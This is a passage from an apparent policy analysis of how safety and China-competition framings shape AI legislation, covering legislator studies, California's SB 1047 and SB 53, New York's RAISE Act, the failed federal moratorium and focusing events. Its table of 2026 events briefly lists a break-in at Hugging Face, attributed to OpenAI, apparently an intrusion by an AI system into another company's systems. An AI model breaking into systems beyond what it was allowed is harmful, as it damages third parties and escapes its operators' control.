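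These officials wanted rules on AI, much as voters do, but AI was hardly part of their work. Fifty-seven per cent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent didn't feel well enough informed to make any. Results for local officials can't be generalized to Congress, and the second survey took place in 2023, when alarm about AI was unusually high. Still, the results suggest that studies of the gap between voters and officials should examine what officials attend to as well as what they believe.

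The political scientist Daniel Schiff has examined attention directly in two studies, an experiment on state legislators and one tracking messages from Congress over time. His doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), covers both lines of research, so they are less independent than studies by separate teams would be.

### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021, Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email the offices of every US state legislator, about 7,300 in all. They published the results in the Policy Studies Journal in 2023 as *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*.

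Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. The email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, in the control group, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Each of these three types had either a competition frame, which stressed AI's economic and geopolitical importance, or an ethics frame, which stressed its social effects.

One of the stories in Schiff and Schiff's (2024) *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

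The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI in December 2021. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it, but not if they only opened the email.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 offices had engaged in the control group, 128 out of 1,000 would have engaged in the expert information group and 134 in the story group. The difference between the two was small, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that they worked equally well. This surprised them, because people who work on AI policy put so much faith in technical expertise.

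Legislators of both parties engaged as readily with emails that used the ethics frame as with those that used the competition frame. This result doesn't support Samm Sacks's remark that attaching the word "China" to something gets it done in Washington, at least when the aim is to get a state legislator to click. State legislators don't run defence policy or control chip exports, so a contest with China may matter less to them than to members of Congress.

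The experiment is only indirect evidence about the rivalry between competition and *safety*. A wrongful arrest is a present harm and falls outside the safety frame, so we don't know how many offices would have clicked on a story about an engineered virus or an AI system that its operators couldn't stop. Neither frame was better at attracting attention, but because each office got just one email, the experiment can't show whether a legislator who reads about China then has less time for anything else.

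Better-resourced legislatures engaged far more. Some states have full-time legislators with large staffs, while other legislatures meet for only about a month a year. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI legislation also engaged far more, but few such states may now be left. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 191 AI-related state bills in 2023, up 440 per cent in one year. A legislator who has already sat through several debates on AI may be less curious about a webinar. The lack of a party difference may not have lasted either. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*, which draws partly on a survey of 129 state legislators, examines how an issue that began as bipartisan becomes partisan.

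### From a click to a vote

*When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators. It found that stories could weaken legislators' support, although the researchers had expected them to help. The AI experiment measured engagement, not positions on a bill, so a story about a wrongful arrest could in principle have led a legislator to click while making them less likely to vote for the bill it was meant to promote.

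There is also evidence that information changes legislators' positions. In field experiments for his dissertation, Adam Zelizer found that learning about proposals through staff briefings, cues and group deliberation affected the positions legislators took. On average, information increased support by making legislators less uncertain, but it had the most influence on bills they were already ideologically inclined to favour. If the same is true of AI, a briefing on catastrophic risk would strengthen support for regulation among sympathetic legislators and do much less to persuade opponents.

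ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, began meeting British politicians in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement. It wanted politicians to see that their colleagues also took the problem seriously. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 initial briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, with the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

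ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. It also says that more than 110 UK lawmakers joined a coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat, and that ControlAI's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. Describing superintelligence as a national security threat uses security language, but it belongs to the safety frame because the threat is the technology, not a rival country.

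The campaign has also produced legislative proposals. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored an amendment that would create statutory powers over catastrophic AI risk. Labour MP Alex Sobel separately introduced a private member's bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

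A fair number of politicians will publicly endorse the safety frame when someone explains it to them in person, but it is much less clear how many of them the briefings persuaded. ControlAI was assessing its own campaign and had no comparison group, and politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

### Does public discussion lead Congress?

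In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether Congress would pay more attention to AI if voters became more worried about it. He collected 4.9 million tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all posted on Twitter (now X) from January 2017 to December 2019. He also gathered every New York Times article that mentioned artificial intelligence, as a rough guide to the national mood.

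Schiff identified frames by keyword, much as CSET did in its press study. He started with terms from earlier research, added related words and checked their relevance. A tweet or article counted under a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count under several. The ethics frame included bias, inequality, transparency, human rights and safety. The innovation frame was about productivity and growth, and the competition frame was mostly about losing a contest with China. The percentages below come from his counts.

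| Source | Items about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 5.0% | 18.9% | 3.9% |
| Congress tweets | 1,477 | 28.0% | 28.2% | 12.7% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 67.9% | 89.6% | 68.5% |

The Times figures are so high partly because a long article has many more chances than a tweet to contain a keyword. Changes within one source are therefore more informative than differences between sources. In congressional tweets about AI, the share using an ethics frame grew from almost none in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, when it overtook innovation. The share using a competition frame grew from almost none to about a quarter. Both frames grew over the same three years, so the tweets show no sign that competition displaced ethics.

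Schiff then added up the tweets and articles for each week and tested whether attention in one group predicted attention in another. In the simpler of his two methods, he compared two groups' attention within the same week, after adjusting for trends and for the tendency of each week's attention to resemble the previous week's. This shows whether attention from the public and Congress rises and falls together, but it is poor evidence of whose attention changes first.

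The other method, vector autoregression, uses the order of events. It predicts each group's attention from the recent past of all three groups. With the two-week history that Schiff chose, the equation for Congress is roughly:

*Congress this week = constant + effect of Congress's last two weeks + effect of the public's last two weeks + effect of the Times's last two weeks + error*

There are matching equations for the public and the Times. The equation for Congress includes Congress's own past tweets so that the public isn't credited with what those tweets already predict. If members of Congress tend to tweet about AI in bursts that last several weeks, last week's tweets from Congress will predict much of this week's. The public *leads* Congress if the public's earlier tweets improve the prediction after everything else in the equation is accounted for. Schiff used the fitted equations to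 trace what usually happened to Congress's tweets in the weeks after an unexpected jump in the public's.

The two methods gave the same pattern. The figures below, from the same-week comparison, show how Congress's weekly tweets changed when the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically varied.

| Subject of the tweets | Extra tweets from Congress | Change from baseline | p |
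|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

In the vector autoregression, the public's attention to AI accounted for about 9 or 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's. Congress had little influence on the public. A similar rise in tweets from Congress went with an increase of only 2.4 per cent in tweets from the public.

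Schiff summarises this by saying that the public influences policymakers only when it discusses AI's economic side. He compared each frame in the public's tweets only with the same frame in Congress's tweets. Congress tweeted more about innovation when the public did, but he could not detect a response when the public tweeted more about ethics. He didn't test whether public talk about the economy makes Congress pay attention to ethics.

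Congress may still have responded to public discussion of AI ethics. It sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so a real effect could easily go undetected, and the estimated increase of 13 per cent isn't far below the 20 per cent for innovation. The result for competition is more striking, because the estimate is close to zero even though Congress was tweeting about the subject more and more. Members probably picked up the competition frame somewhere other than public discussion. Schiff suggests that they were listening to military and geopolitical experts. China's 2017 AI plan also gave officials a reason to talk about competition whether or not the public was interested.

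### Why leading is not causing

Suppose a company unveils a new chatbot, enthusiasts tweet about it that day, and a senator's office posts about it the following week. In a vector autoregression, the public would appear to lead the senator, but she was reacting to the chatbot and would have posted the same message if nobody else had tweeted. People can also tweet about a scheduled hearing before it takes place. Their tweets help predict what Congress says, although Congress prompted them by scheduling the hearing.

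Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out focusing events and other outside influences. He thinks hidden causes are less likely to explain the link between the public and Congress because the influence ran so strongly one way. But a common cause would produce the same one-way pattern if enthusiasts react faster than congressional offices.

His "public" is also unusual. People who put #AI in their tweets are probably much more interested in the technology than most voters, which may be why they wrote about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics. Barberá and colleagues (2019) examined 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, though more attentive groups, such as a party's own supporters, had some influence.

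Research on state legislators also suggests that attentive groups matter more. *Bottom Up?* analyses more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have the stronger influence. Unlike a poll, which counts every respondent equally, a legislator may mostly notice the few people who are already active in politics.

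### Why officials might neglect what voters want

One explanation for the gap is that voters pay little attention to AI, so legislators can ignore what they want at little risk. If so, officials should pay more attention to AI when the public does. Schiff's result for AI in general and the jump in support for regulation that Hatz and colleagues found both fit this explanation. But ChatGPT drew the attention of voters and officials at the same time, so officials may have been responding to it rather than to voters.

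Greater public attention to AI may not lead legislators to pay more attention to safety. In Schiff's data, it was associated with more messages from Congress about AI in general and about its economic side, but with no clear increase in messages about ethics. If voters make AI a bigger issue, officials could respond with plans for economic growth.

Chueri and Törnberg found a gap of this kind in the 33 parliaments they studied. Radical-right parties talk mostly about AI's opportunities, although earlier research links voting for them with exposure to automation. Low salience is a plausible reason, because people who vote for these parties over immigration or national decline put little pressure on them over AI. Even in 2026, less than 1 per cent of all speeches were about AI and work, and only 2.3 per cent of the policy responses in those speeches were proposals to compensate workers.

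Another explanation is that officials hear mainly from industry. Technology companies supplied more than a third of the witnesses on AI in Congress in 2025, and they often use the competition frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes what companies wrote when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition". But Trump had already made dominance in AI the official policy, so the companies may have been saying what they expected officials to like.

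In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach argues that the witnesses at the Senate's "Oversight of A.I." hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that senators adopted their way of talking. Her own list of witnesses is more mixed. She classes 8 of the 21 as industry alone. Another five had some present or past connection to industry, but they included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee.

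Leach's evidence on language is stronger, though not all of it fits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's productive uses, without the caveat. This order is what we would expect if senators were repeating what industry told them. But Senator Cory Booker said that the genie was out of the bottle at the first hearing, before Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said it at the third.

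Blumenthal also dismissed pausing AI development. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared the industry to a gold rush. People who say AI is inevitable can weaken a safety proposal without mentioning China, so industry could push safety down the agenda in ways that a count of speeches about competition would miss.

The email experiment counts against the strongest version of the industry explanation. If companies had already convinced state legislators that only competition mattered, the ethics emails should have attracted fewer clicks. A weaker version is still possible, in which legislators are willing to listen to others but hear from industry far more often. A think tank that sends one email can't match companies that keep lobbyists in the capital all year. The think tank's emails also got the least response in the legislatures with the fewest staff, which are probably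 the least able to check what a lobbyist tells them.

Legislators may also not know what voters want. In a field experiment reported in Kalla (2018), *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, most state legislators showed little interest in learning about public opinion, and Kalla concludes that they misperceive it as a result. If he is right, another poll showing that a large majority supports AI safety rules would change little, because the legislators who most needed to see it wouldn't read it. Groups that get constituents to contact their own representatives may do better. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, according to the forum post on its work.

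Schiff's data can't show how much each explanation matters. The tweets end in 2019 and the emails went out in 2021, before ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026. Those incidents are a better test because they could raise public concern without changing who has access to officials. If low salience was the main obstacle, safety should rise on the agenda as voters start to care about it. If industry's access matters more, officials should talk about AI more often but keep describing it in the industry's terms.

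## Why did some states pass safety laws while Washington spoke of competition?

In September 2025, two months after the White House published *Winning the Race*, California enacted the first American law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. New York followed in December.

State governments in general don't worry about catastrophe more than Washington does. By 2025, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 18. Eleven committees gave economic growth as a motive, and the reports covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. None considered the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, though 48 per cent of the research used for comparison did. Only 13 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm,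 against 57 per cent of the research. The comparison is a little unfair, because the research came from a collection of papers that catalogue AI risks. Even so, catastrophe was a minor subject in most state capitals, with California and New York as exceptions.

### How AI bills become partisan

Robin Jacobson, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff studied why early state AI bills often had support from both parties and why some lost it. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The replies came from 44 states, not including California. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators.

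Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three per cent agreed more with a statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern than with one that its benefits for innovation were tremendous. The parties disagreed about method, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal regulation. Most Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer them incentives.

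Jacobson and her colleagues also looked for patterns in how 91 of the legislators answered twelve of the questions. The largest pattern, which accounted for 53.9 per cent of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation at one end to support for ethics and regulation at the other. Party had little to do with where legislators fell on this range in early 2022.

They then examined how legislators debated AI laws in three states.

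| Law | Main provision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | The public can inspect software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews a video interview | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely only on AI to choose interviewees must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
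| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing systems for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools must pause new purchases of facial recognition | Republicans divided |

They identified four things in these debates that can set off a partisan fight. One is how sponsors define the problem. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that it was. The sponsor, a Republican, then focused on transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

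The choice of policy tool can have the same effect. Illinois legislators of both parties supported requiring employers to notify applicants. Two years later, some Republicans objected to a data reporting requirement, although the amendment included no way to enforce it.

Who testifies also matters. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the restrictions on facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed them. Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to, but both parties were equally willing to consult academics on specific questions.

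The last trigger is the policy subsystem that takes up the issue. AI had no subsystem of its own in these years, so advocates could attach the new issue to whichever policy area favoured their aims, which Jacobson and her colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's sponsors combined policing with education, and the bill avoided some of the usual party conflict over criminal justice. Subsystem shopping differs from venue shopping, in which advocates look for a sympathetic institution. A facial-recognition bill goes to the same legislature whether its sponsor presents it as a policing bill or a schools bill, but the choice affects which groups testify and which loyalties matter.

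The cases also show that businesses can want regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, helped draft Idaho's law. Its members stood to lose money if software led judges to release more defendants without bail.

Agreement on a weak rule may not last. Democrats may accept it as a first step while Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one, which Schiff and his co-authors call "pseudo-consensus". When they published in 2026, they thought the chance of passing bipartisan laws was shrinking as lobbying became better organised and the parties took positions.

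The study covers only bills that became law before ChatGPT's release, none of which concerned catastrophe or China. Applying its findings to frontier models is therefore a guess, but they suggest that bills on catastrophic risk have an advantage in winning support from both parties. The parties have fought over racial discrimination for decades but have no long record of fighting over engineered viruses or runaway software. A bill on catastrophic risk could still divide legislators if it imposes heavy duties and prompts well-organised companies to lobby.

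### Different places, different remedies

Where people discuss AI affects what they propose to do about it. Researchers coded 1,035 statements about AI made in Germany between November 2017 and November 2019, a year either side of the country's national AI strategy. The statements came from two leading newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation.

Technology, commerce and education were prominent in the newspapers, parliament and the consultation. Civil rights and health got relatively more attention in the newspapers, while work and the running of government got more in the other two. The proposed remedies differed more than the problems did. Investment and incentives were prominent in parliament, as were information and education, while the newspapers gave most space to regulation and to steps that companies and other private bodies could take themselves. Regulation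 became more prominent in both after the government adopted its strategy, so the differences were shrinking.

Only parliament was strictly a venue, because a newspaper can't decide policy. The study also didn't measure concern about catastrophe. But its finding about remedies probably applies to American states too, because their powers are so different from those of Congress. In Washington, someone who presents AI as a contest with China can ask for chip controls, research money or military spending. A state legislature has little or no say over most of that, so the competition frame is mainly useful there as an argument against passing a bill.

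### SB 1047 and the argument about China

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them.

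Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not release it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the system.

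Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Several opponents used the competition argument. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. It also warned that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal rules, unlike a patchwork of state laws, would help the United States keep its advantage over China. It added that biological and nuclear threats were national security matters for federal agencies. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised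 "a single provision of the bill".

Competition with China is a weaker argument against a state law than against a federal one. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin takes jobs and tax revenue out of California, but it remains American, so the move does little to help China. Andreessen Horowitz itself claimed that developers could avoid the California bill's burdens by moving out of state. If so, the bill threatened California's lead over Texas much more than it threatened the country's lead over China.

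Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress, and many of their objections had nothing to do with China. A group of California House members complained that the bill focused on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglected immediate ones such as deepfakes and disinformation (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that it had "very little public safety benefit" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024). Wiener answered that the risks were well documented and that the leading developers themselves acknowledged them.

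Wiener removed some of the provisions that companies disliked most, including a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and both houses passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

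In his veto message, Newsom didn't mention China, and he rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that California had no role in regulating national security risks. He pointed out early on that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he worried about curtailing innovation. The economic advantage he clearly had in mind was California's. But a veto message isn't a full account of a governor's motives, and *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against the bill, which would have set a national standard in practice.

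### What changed in a year

Newsom set up a working group of academics and other experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then added many of its recommendations to SB 53, a smaller bill already before the legislature. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

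| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act with agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
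| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws that passed impose much lighter duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the July draft of SB 53 a "light-touch approach". It required companies to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but didn't set a standard for managing them. The committee proposed adding annual audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't include them. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53 put into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

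One of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 was that it could miss small but dangerous models. The same is true of the later law, SB 53, which also targets models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This objection therefore can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

The change in sponsors doesn't explain much either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the other two sponsors stayed. The Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so its absence may have made SB 53 easier to present as moderate.

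Industry's position changed only in part. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal rules but that AI progress "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

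OpenAI was still making the competition argument in August 2025, when its chief of global affairs, Lehane (2025), warned Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules that burdened American firms. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if such rules had held back California's aerospace industry. He also asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency, though he didn't name SB 53 in the letter. Lehane said the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so it is hard to believe that the state's rules would have burdened OpenAI much.

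Companies warned about China both times, and Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. Their warnings may well have helped weaken the second bill, but they didn't stop it.

The federal turn towards competition also removed one of the better arguments against a state safety law. In 2024 opponents could say that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. Newsom's veto message cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, and House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes Lofgren as saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". By September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted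 by governor* (2025) quotes an official statement that California was protecting its residents while "pressing the federal government to act".

So much changed in one year that nobody can be certain which change mattered most. The lighter duties seem the best explanation, because New York followed the same pattern. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the penalties. The changes also weakened the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since New York's law now resembled California's.

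The state Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0, according to the committee's analysis, but the senators voted before Wiener added the requirements for safety plans and incident reports in July. The version they approved was mainly about protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster, so the vote isn't evidence that every senator supported rules on catastrophic risk.

California also talked about competitiveness. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to encourage innovation as well as protect the public. This resembles the "hybrid" language that Schiff found in federal documents, which presented trust in AI as a means to economic growth. In California, though, this language accompanied a law with binding duties, which took effect on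 1 January 2026. Anthropic had already published a compliance plan covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

SB 53 doesn't require audits, so it leaves open who should check what companies publish. Two other California bills from 2025 addressed that question. SB 813, as Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it in mid-2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state from 2027. It applied only to audits that another state law required, so it would not by itself have made any frontier developer undergo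 one.

### Congress and the moratorium

Opponents of state AI laws could try to block many of them at once through preemption, in which Congress overrides state law on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz proposed a version that made some federal broadband money conditional on states complying with the moratorium.

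On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had led the Republican opposition. Her state has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations. She briefly agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, but withdrew after deciding that the wording still put such laws at risk. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the moratorium.

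The lopsided vote exaggerates how strong the opposition was. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for something that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the competition argument still failed despite support from the White House and much of the industry.

Children's safety was a good answer to the competition argument because most rules protecting children have no plausible connection with the AI race. A law that keeps a chatbot from having sexual conversations with a twelve-year-old doesn't delay the next frontier model, so the argument's third step, that safety rules slow the leader down, fails for these rules. Supporters also don't have to prove that a catastrophe is coming. Parents can tell a senator what has already happened to their own child, whereas advocates of SB 1047 had to describe events that hadn't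 occurred.

States' rights, the principle that states should govern themselves on many matters, gave Republicans a reason to oppose their own party's leaders without appearing to favour regulation. Governors and attorneys general wanted to keep the power to write AI laws, even if they disagreed about what those laws should say. In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's terms, opponents had moved the question out of technology policy, where companies could present it as a contest with China, and into child protection and federalism, where Republicans had other commitments.

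Advocates of SB 1047 also had to get two legislative chambers and a governor to accept new duties, while the moratorium's opponents only had to stop a change. People with very different concerns could join that opposition. Groups worried about catastrophe were among them, so the vote isn't a clear test of whether their argument or the one about children was more persuasive. It does show that laws on catastrophic risk can survive because of support for other kinds of law.

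After the defeat, supporters of preemption tried and failed to put it into the annual defence bill, then turned to executive action, which needed no vote in Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that again named American dominance in AI as the goal. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

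An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would. He told them to exempt state laws on children's safety. That exemption addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, but it didn't protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which could still be overridden when Congress returned to preemption in 2026.

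## Which events draw attention to risk, and which to competition?

The success of a cheap Chinese model in January 2025 drew attention to competition with China. That year Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and tried to discourage states from regulating AI. Several events in 2026 drew attention to what AI could do, and politicians of both parties cited them as reasons to act. By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.

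The table compares five events against Birkland's criteria for a focusing event: suddenness, rarity, actual or possible harm to a particular community, and news that reaches officials and the public at the same time.

| Event | Date | Sudden? | Visible harm | Who was blamed | Frame that gained | What officials did within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model | January 2025 | The market's reaction was | About $1 trillion off US shares | China, as a rival | Competition | Trump gave a warning; Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China |
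| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Partly | None | Nobody | Safety, and to some extent competition | The Treasury and Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Yes | Intrusion into another company's systems | OpenAI | Safety | State attorneys general told OpenAI to keep evidence |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation | 8 September 2026 | Yes | None | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety | Senators opened an inquiry and worked on bills |
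| Technology outages | 11–17 November 2026 | Yes | Grounded flights, failed services | No single culprit | Neither, clearly | Officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack |

The outages easily meet most of the definition, but nobody has shown that AI caused them. Among the events that clearly involved AI, the break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition best. Congress seems to have reacted fastest to Coxon's resignation, even though it fits the definition worst.

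### A market shock from China

DeepSeek's R1 rivalled the leading American models at a lower cost, but investors didn't panic until a week after its release. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 per cent, a loss of nearly $600 billion, according to *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025). Without the panic, R1 might have remained an indicator that specialists watched.

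The visible harm was financial and fell on shareholders, but officials were more concerned that America might lose its lead. President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" and that American industries had to concentrate on winning. But Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that he also welcomed the prospect of a cheaper way to build AI.

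Two days after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) presents the bill as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would also have barred American investment in Chinese AI, but it had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025).

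In April, a House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Adam Thierer told its members how to beat China, and his account for the R Street Institute lists eight proposals, including overriding state AI rules or putting a moratorium on them. Others covered energy supplies, skilled immigration and copyright. Most of these ideas were older than R1. Thierer was attaching solutions he already had to the problem of the moment, as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur. Hawley used the same event to argue for much heavier government intervention.

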